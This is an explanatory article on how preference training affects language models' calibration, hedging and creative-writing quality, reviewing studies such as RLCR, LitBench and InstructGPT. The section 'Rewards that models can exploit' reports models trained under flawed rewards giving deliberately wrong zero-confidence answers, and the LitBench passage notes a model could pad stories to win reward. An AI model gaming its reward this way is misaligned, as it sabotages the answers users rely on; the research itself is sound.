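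Measuring the model's own knowledge helps less when the evidence is mixed. R-Tuning needs a single correct answer to compare against. The variant without an answer key checks whether ten answers agree, so a model that says all ten times that the supplement works would learn to add "I am sure". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) proposes that a model should state each claim as decisively as its confidence warrants. A model could meet that standard and still mislead the user about the supplement if its confidence is misplaced.

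The same standard is more useful for long answers because it applies to each claim separately. A model can state plainly that Barack Obama is an American politician and hedge about the year of his birth. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that long answers usually mix correct and incorrect claims. Some long answers mislead without containing anything false.

Preference data doesn't solve the problem if raters don't know that the evidence is mixed. A rater who hasn't read the trials may choose the answer that sounds more definite, just as a contractor who hasn't read them may write a definite answer. An expert who has read them could improve the training data by writing answers or by choosing between them.

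## Does preference training make a model's confidence more accurate?

A rater who picks the more definite answer, whether or not the evidence supports it, rewards the model for sounding sure. Preference training could therefore improve a model's answers while making its confidence less accurate. Experiments partly confirm this, but the results depend on how researchers measure the model's confidence and how they score its accuracy.

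### Measuring calibration

If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of many answers, about 70% of them are right. The most common measure of the gap is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the differences:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\big|$$

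Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - a_i)^2$$

The model's confidence in answer $i$ is $q_i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both measures. Suppose two models each get six of ten questions right:

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
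|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five questions (four right), 50% on five (two right) | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| B | 60% on all ten questions (six right) | 0 | 0.24 |

Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Although Model A is slightly overconfident, its answers at 90% confidence are correct more often than those at 50%, which improves its Brier score. *AUROC* measures only how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A's AUROC is 0.71, and Model B's is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

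*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example of how a model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be inaccurate. Training a model only to reduce calibration error pushed it towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

A model's confidence can also mean several things:

- **Token probability:** how probable the model makes an answer, which researchers read from the network or estimate by asking the same question many times.
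- **Stated confidence:** the number or phrase the model gives when someone asks how sure it is.
- **Hedged wording:** phrases such as "I think it's" in an ordinary answer.

Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree. For example, a model asked for the capital of Mauritania might answer Nouakchott in only six of ten samples, yet state 95% confidence and word the answer without hedging.

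Users normally see only an answer's wording, and they treat an unhedged answer as confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the opening words of answers about obscure capital cities. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

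### Probabilities before and after training

The best-known evidence that preference training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions against its accuracy (reprinted in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. Because the plots show only these two versions, they can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the SFT before it.

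In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained Mistral-7B with a version given SFT and a version given SFT followed by DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Across more than 650 tests on several model families, pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while released chat models were often overconfident.

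Their explanation is based on the training loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the cross-entropy loss. Pretraining and SFT therefore push the model to correct the error if it can learn to recognize such questions, but preference training has no built-in pressure to do so.

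The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows how preference training can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the first is right on 60% of such questions. If the reward model scores the first answer one point higher because it sounds more plausible, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the model's odds of giving that answer rise from 1.5 to about 11. It now gives the first answer 92% of the time, though that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

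Models can also be miscalibrated without preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

A well-calibrated model can still make things up. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. For example, they expect such a model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays if a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear only once.

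Developers can also partly restore calibration after preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, a DPO model had an ECE of 0.195. Rescaling its probabilities with a single setting lowered this to 0.113, and further fine-tuning that took calibration into account lowered it to 0.024. The SFT part of that training alone gave high accuracy but poor calibration.

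### Raters and reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues looked for the source of overconfident wording in four public preference datasets. Contrary to their expectation, raters didn't favor expressions of certainty. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected answers than in preferred ones. Hedges did worse, appearing in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. Raters seemed to prefer plain statements, which readers also take as confident.

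A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias than the raters did. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities with different opening phrases as answers. On average, it scored plain statements 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged wording implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. However, short opening phrases are an artificial test.

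When prompted to show how sure they were, OpenAI's pretrained and SFT models from the GPT-3 family hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF version did the opposite.

Newer reward models still have this problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model it tested scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A correction reduced this bias in all the models.

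Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias towards high stated confidence. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of each answer and 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when raters had originally rejected the answer. Since the copies were otherwise identical, the quality of the answer can't explain the preference.

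### Does stated confidence get worse?

Leng and colleagues write that RLHF makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. The table gives ECE for Llama3-8B when it answered without written reasoning. The last column shows ECE after RLHF with a reward model that the researchers had retrained to give higher scores for high confidence on winning answers and low confidence on losing ones.

| Test | SFT | RLHF | RLHF, corrected reward model |
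|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.479 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 |

Plain RLHF lowered ECE on four of the six tests. With Mistral-7B, it raised ECE slightly on five of the six.

Llama3-8B's calibration improved because its accuracy rose, while its average confidence stayed about the same or rose slightly. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, so the ECE figures imply that average confidence went from about 93% to 94%.

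The last column shows that preference data can make stated confidence more accurate if developers build the data for that purpose. The corrected reward model required no answer key, because preferred answers stood in for correct ones. Preference is a reasonable guide to correctness only where raters can recognize a correct answer and don't just reward whatever sounds convincing.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence that preference-trained models can still report their confidence fairly well. The researchers asked RLHF models for four guesses, each with a probability, and took the most probable guess. They compared its stated probability with how often the same model gave its most common answer in ten samples. The figures are expected calibration error (ECE).

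| Model | Confidence measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT | Stated | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | Sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4 | Stated | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Sampled answers | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Stated | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.231 |

Stated confidence did better in every case, although nobody had fine-tuned these models to state it well. Asking for several guesses helped, perhaps because it made the models consider alternatives. On TriviaQA, however, Llama's stated confidence was worse than its sampled answers for identifying which answers were most reliable.

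Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities, and that asking the model to state its confidence recovered some of the lost calibration. Their results show that useful information about confidence survives preference training. They did not compare stated confidence before and after RLHF, so the results do not show that preference training created that information.

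Preference training can make a model's answers more accurate without making its confidence more accurate. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and DPO with reducing some false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA are consistent with this. But if a model improves from 60% to 75% correct and sounds certain in every answer, users still can't tell from its tone which answers are wrong.

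### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose raters always prefer a correct answer to a hedge, and a hedge to a wrong answer. Their ranking is sensible, but it doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers instead of hedging.

Give the three outcomes scores $C > H > W$, for correct, hedged and wrong. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $pC + (1-p)W$ on average and hedging earns $H$. Answering therefore pays when

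$$p > \frac{H - W}{C - W}$$

The ranking allows any threshold between 0 and 1. To set one, score a correct answer +1, a hedge 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. Answering then pays when $p - c(1-p) > 0$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% sure earns 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Other penalties give very different rules:

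| Points for a wrong answer | Answer only above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| −1 | 50% |
| −3 | 75% |
| −9 | 90% |

A reward model learns something about the sizes of the gaps between answers' rewards, because it fits how often raters choose each answer. If correct answers beat hedges 73% of the time and hedges beat wrong answers 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gaps are about 1 and 2.9. Answering then earns more reward on average than hedging when the model's chance of being correct is above about 75%. If the two rates are swapped, that threshold is about 25%.

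But these gaps measure how consistently raters choose, not how much harm a mistake does. Raters might prefer a hedge to a wrong film title 95% of the time, and prefer a hedge to a wrong drug dose just as often. If raters always agree, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the threshold depends on training details unrelated to risk.

A developer could build preference pairs in which a hedged answer is preferred whenever the model's sampled answers are right less than 75% of the time. The useful information would then come from measuring the model's accuracy and choosing the threshold. The developer could use the same information to write SFT examples, as R-Tuning does in a simpler form.

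### Rewarding the true probability

A single threshold doesn't suit every use. Another option is to have the model state its confidence, so that users can apply their own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is one point for a correct answer minus a Brier penalty:

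$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

As before, $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$. It is positive when $q$ is below $p$ and negative when $q$ is above it, so the best report is $q = p$. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% yields 0.36 on average, while stating 100% yields 0.20 and stating 30% yields 0.27.

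At $q = p$ the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. It rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. For comparison, they trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, and a separate classifier to predict which of that model's answers were right. The last two columns show averages over six tests of other kinds.

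| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, its ECE equaled its share of wrong answers and its AUROC was 0.5, as if it had claimed near-certainty every time. On other tests, this training made calibration worse than the pretrained model's, while RLCR made it much better.

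Neither RLCR nor the classifier used preferences. RLCR's reward came from an answer key, and its training started from a pretrained model that had not been through RLHF. The classifier learned by ordinary supervised training and came close to RLCR, so most of the improvement came from labels showing which of the model's answers were right. RLCR needed only one model, though, and did slightly better on unfamiliar questions.

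### Rewards that models can exploit

A small change to this reward can train a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied which rewards have this fault. Under the Brier penalty alone, the highest possible reward is zero, and a model can always get it by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Models trained that way gave almost no correct answers.

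Keeping the point for correctness but doubling the Brier penalty creates a less obvious problem. The expected reward at the true confidence becomes

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

This is negative when $p$ is below one half, so on hard questions a model gets more reward for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues saw this with Qwen2.5-3B on a version of the missing-paragraph questions. Its accuracy was lower than with a reward for correctness only, at 53% instead of 63% on easy questions and 10% instead of 21% on hard ones. Some models trained with such rewards replied "Unknown" with zero confidence.

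Tan and colleagues also prove that safe rewards correspond to scores averaged over many abstention thresholds. In the RLCR reward, a threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, a correct answer earns +1, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model that states confidence $q$ answers at every threshold below $q$ and abstains at the rest, so its total is

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{if right}, \qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{if wrong}$$

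These are exactly the two values of the RLCR reward. Weighting the thresholds differently produces rewards that encourage overconfidence or underconfidence. In experiments on three small models, stated confidence mostly shifted in the predicted direction.

Other work changes how the model reports its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can use only the confidence values a model already produces. Before training, these cluster at a few points on the scale.

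SFT could supply the missing values, but it may have side effects. Damani and colleagues tried a short SFT stage before RLCR on mathematics, using 500 examples with written discussions of uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but considerably lowered accuracy on other kinds of question. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead reads confidence from a part of the model that training can adjust directly, rather than from sampled words.

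### Predicting its own behaviour

Stating a probability of being right is one example of a broader skill, predicting one's own behavior. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested nine versions of this skill in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, including predicting how likely the model was to answer correctly and whether a change to the prompt would alter its answer. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five samples did.

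Three open models each improved on average after reinforcement learning that rewarded predictions matching previously measured behaviour. Training on one type of question often helped with other types too, although the gains were uneven. SFT on the same data did not transfer reliably. Performance collapsed on questions unlike those in training, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

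This comparison is stronger evidence against SFT than most others of confidence training, because both methods used the same data. It is not evidence that preferences help, since the reward depended on what the model had done and no one judged which prediction was better. The advantage could come from learning on the model's own attempts, from the negative signal, or from both.

The training also may not involve self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict their own and one another's behaviour and found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. The training may teach general patterns in how language models behave, which would still help estimate when an answer is likely to be wrong.

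### Tests that reward guessing

Developers who know how to train for calibration may still have little reason to do it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could rate "I don't know" below an answer with made-up facts.

Under right-or-wrong grading, the penalty $c$ is zero, so the threshold is also zero. A model with no information about a person's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

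Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Their example penalty for a 75% threshold is 2, but the formula gives 3. They want established tests to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the main tests reward guessing. Nature published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when unsure.

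AA-Omniscience, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, does count abstentions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. The technology site Live in the Future lists figures for three earlier models, including GPT-5.5, which answered 57% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of 100 questions, that is 57 right answers, about 37 wrong answers and about six abstentions.

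The hallucination rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, although the site gives all three models an accuracy of about 57%. Models with similar knowledge can therefore differ widely in how often they guess. A low rate does not by itself show good calibration, because a model that abstained on every question would score 0%.

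## Does subjective quality need comparisons between answers?

People's judgements are the only standard available on matters of taste, because no record shows which of two poems is better. The usual case for preference training is that people are better at judging writing than at producing it. Most readers can pick the funnier of two jokes without being able to write either. A model that learns from people's choices may therefore be able to surpass their writing, whereas copying their demonstrations would limit it to their talent.

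Touvron and colleagues argue for comparisons in their report on Llama 2. Many of the team had at first preferred demonstrations, which give a denser training signal than comparisons. But even skilled annotators wrote very differently from one another, and the SFT model learned to reproduce their poor answers along with their good ones. The team thought that annotators were more consistent when they compared answers. As RLHF went on, the worst answers gradually disappeared from the model's output. The team also thought that the model could write in ways that "even the best annotators may not chart", and that annotators could still judge the results, much as people who can't paint can criticize a painting.

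The first of this argument's two claims is weaker, because a developer who wants to get rid of poor answers can delete the poor demonstrations. Surpassing the best demonstrator is harder to do by copying, and judging can help. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve. If the model writes 16 answers and a perfect judge picks the best, that answer will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the model's mean, or better than about 96% of what it writes. A judge whose scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality still gets half of that gain. Nobody has to write a better answer, but the model must already be able to produce one occasionally.

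### Summaries and instructions

The first strong evidence came from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. The supervised baseline was fine-tuned to imitate those summaries. Preference training used RLHF with about 65,000 comparisons from paid labelers. A good summary, by the study's criteria, conveyed the post faithfully to someone who could not read it.

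Labelers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. On a seven-point scale, 45% of the summaries from a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters got the top overall score, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users. The supervised model roughly matched the Reddit users whose summaries it was trained on, while the preference-trained model clearly surpassed them.

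The summaries improved most in how much important information they covered. In one example, a man asks for advice about a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the date, the beach and his question about what to bring. The preference-trained model's summary adds that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous.

The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. After correction for length, labelers still preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. A more basic limitation is that the demonstrations were quick notes by people who had never seen the labelers' criteria. The experiment shows that comparisons can make up for mediocre demonstrations, but not that SFT on carefully written summaries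 would have failed.

Ouyang and colleagues came closer to that test with InstructGPT, because contractors wrote the demonstrations for the purpose. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, so taste mattered a lot. Labelers preferred the RLHF models to the SFT model, the SFT model to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and prompted GPT-3 to plain GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and to prompted GPT-3 in 71%. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences, so the models had not merely learned the first group's quirks.

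The choice of demonstrations mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which consist mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Both versions did worse than the SFT model trained on the contractors' much smaller set.

### Copying good writers

Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA, an SFT model, with finished commercial models. They showed crowd workers 300 prompts, each with one answer from LIMA and one from another model, and asked which answer was better or whether neither was. In the table, ties count in LIMA's favour.

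| Other model | LIMA better or tied | Other model better |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic, reinforcement learning from AI feedback) | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 43% | 57% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model needs preference training to write answers people like. The last two rows show that the best preference-trained models of the time were ahead of LIMA, though they also differed from it in pretraining and in how many real users' prompts their developers had seen. Size can't explain Claude's lead, since Claude had 52 billion parameters and LIMA had 65 billion.

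LIMA was trained without a preference loss, but readers' preferences still influenced which answers it learned from. More than half of its training examples came from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where Zhou and colleagues used readers' votes to help find good answers. A Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question and have a score of at least ten. In a side experiment on a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised helpfulness scores by half a point on a six-point scale.

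A later experiment tested how far copying can go with exceptional demonstrators. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of what to write.

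They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to write each passage from its description. The training data excluded the passages that the writers were imitating. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

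The study reports odds ratios, which the table converts into the share of comparisons that the AI passage won.

| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
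| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

Trained writers clearly disfavored the model's passages before fine-tuning, but afterwards favored them modestly for quality and strongly for style. A commercial detector identified 97% of the passages written from instructions alone as AI-generated, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Clichés accounted for part of the trained writers' dislike of detectable passages before fine-tuning, but had no significant effect afterwards.

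GPT-4o had already been through preference training, so the experiment doesn't show what SFT could do with a pretrained model. The comparison was also uneven, because the model trained on each author's complete works while the human writers received 20 excerpts. Both were imitating the authors, so the results don't mean that readers would prefer the model's work to Han Kang's. Still, supervised training led expert readers to prefer the prose of a model whose usual style they disliked.

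This weakens the argument that demonstrators' talent limits SFT, because a developer can choose better demonstrators. They are easy to find for literary style, but few great writers have left thousands of examples of everyday writing, such as declining a wedding invitation or explaining a tax form. For such requests, picking the better of two drafts may be a more practical way to improve the model.

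### What happens to variety

People who ask for a story or a joke usually don't want the same one every time. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both quality and variety in three versions of LLaMA-7B: one with SFT, one with RLHF, and one in which a reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. GPT-4 judged the results.

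Both methods that used a reward model, RLHF and choosing the best of 16 answers, beat SFT at summarizing and following instructions, including on kinds of input absent from training. The SFT model did worse in the instruction tests even though it had been trained to imitate answers from DaVinci003, which had itself been trained with RLHF. RLHF held up best on the hardest of these tests, which used instructions with several linked steps. For summaries, choosing the best of 16 beat RLHF, so using the reward model only to choose answers could provide much of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

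To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post shared many more phrases than the SFT model's and were closer in meaning. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no real difference. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. Picking the best of 16 did not reduce variety on the first two measures, so using a reward model can't fully explain the reduction.

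They also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which should have preserved more of the SFT model's variety, but variety fell further, and so did quality. In initial tests on instruction following, they saw no meaningful loss of variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

Other evidence is mixed. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts. RLHF made Llama 2's factual answers much more uniform, even at settings that normally add randomness, but its answers to creative prompts kept much more of their variety. More uniform answers to factual questions are an improvement if they are correct. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with PPO, DPO and two other preference methods on LLaMA-7B. Averaged over three measures, variety was similar for all five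 methods, although the measure based on meaning showed some differences.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions drew answers that all had the same meaning. But many of those questions have one right answer, so uniform answers to them are weak evidence of a problem with fiction.

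Training data can also fill a model's writing with clichés. *Character-Name Concentration* describes a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a recurring pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. SFT can increase or reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models may be less or more varied than the writing they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in both cases.

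### A taste for the familiar

One explanation for the loss of variety is that raters tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, whatever its other merits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Verbalized Sampling* and test it with HelpSteer, a dataset that rates answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the one that a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. But equally correct answers can differ in quality, and some of the more probable ones may have been clearer.

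To see what such a taste does in training, suppose the reward is the answer's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for familiar text, and the reference model's probability for an answer stands in for how familiar it is. Putting this into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

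$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model produces one of two equally good jokes 75% of the time and the other 25%, the odds of the first joke are 3:1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent is 2, so the odds rise to 9:1 and the model produces the first joke 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6 and the odds rise to 729:1, so the second joke almost disappears even though nobody thought it was worse.

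Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.6. They fitted it to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes this to the KL penalty in the training objective, which it says causes a model to give too much weight to majority opinion. This could happen even if raters had no preference for familiar text. Suppose 73% of readers prefer poem A to poem B, a one-point gap in Bradley-Terry scores, and the starting model writes each equally often. If the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 1, the model learns to write A 73% of the time, in line with readers' tastes. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it writes A almost every time, and the 27% who prefer B hardly ever get it. This would be a sensible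 way to settle raters' disagreements about a factual question, but not about poetry, because readers with a minority taste aren't mistaken.

The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that the model has lost the ability to write other things. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model for a joke about coffee five separate times, it gave the same joke each time. When they asked for five jokes with a probability for each, it gave five different ones. In creative writing, this kind of prompt increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety. The probabilities may not be the reason, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers.

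### Reward models for creative writing

Preference training can improve fiction only if the reward model scores better stories higher. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to the same prompt and readers vote. The winner in each pair had clearly more votes even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them.

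The winning story was also the longer one in about 65% of pairs, so a reward model could have matched that accuracy by always picking the longer story. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. When they skipped this step, the reward model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, and its accuracy levelled off at 70% on a test without the length bias. A writing model trained with such a reward model could raise its score by padding its stories.

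With the corrected data, their best reward models agreed with readers 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training. They also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and people generally preferred the stories the reward model scored highest to those it scored lowest. This test is easier than choosing between two good stories, but it suggests that a judge trained on human fiction can help select AI-written fiction.

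*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance, is much less encouraging. Its benchmark has 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, including fiction, poetry, advertising and other genres. The researchers removed texts with factual errors or serious grammatical faults, and pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators scored the remaining texts for creativity, style and emotional effect.

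| Type of judge | LitBench | *Beyond Correctness* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that outputs a score | 78% (best) | 52.7% (average) |
| Reward model that reasons in writing first | 72% | 65% (average), 82% (best) |
| Chat model without special training | 73% (best) | 53.9% (average), 69% (best) |

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that current RLHF methods mainly learn to detect errors rather than recognize good writing. But its reward models had general training, and one was built for mathematics, while Fein and colleagues trained theirs on stories. The low average is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose reward model is a poor judge of style, but not that preference data can't teach style. The average is also approximate, because two of the four models have almost identical English scores in every genre, which suggests a copying error.

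The benchmark's headline figure for reward models that reason before judging, 81.8%, is one model's English score. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%. Fein and colleagues found that written reasoning made their reward models less accurate, so it isn't clear that reasoning helps a model judge fiction.

More recent projects collect reasons as well as choices. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) tests a reward model for storytelling on 500 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, who explained each decision by citing qualities such as pacing, consistent characters and dramatic impact. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses people's written critiques to improve a reward model and includes LitBench among its tests. A model can learn from a critique that the dialogue was good and the ending weak, which it can't learn from a preference alone.

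### Is being preferred a fair test?

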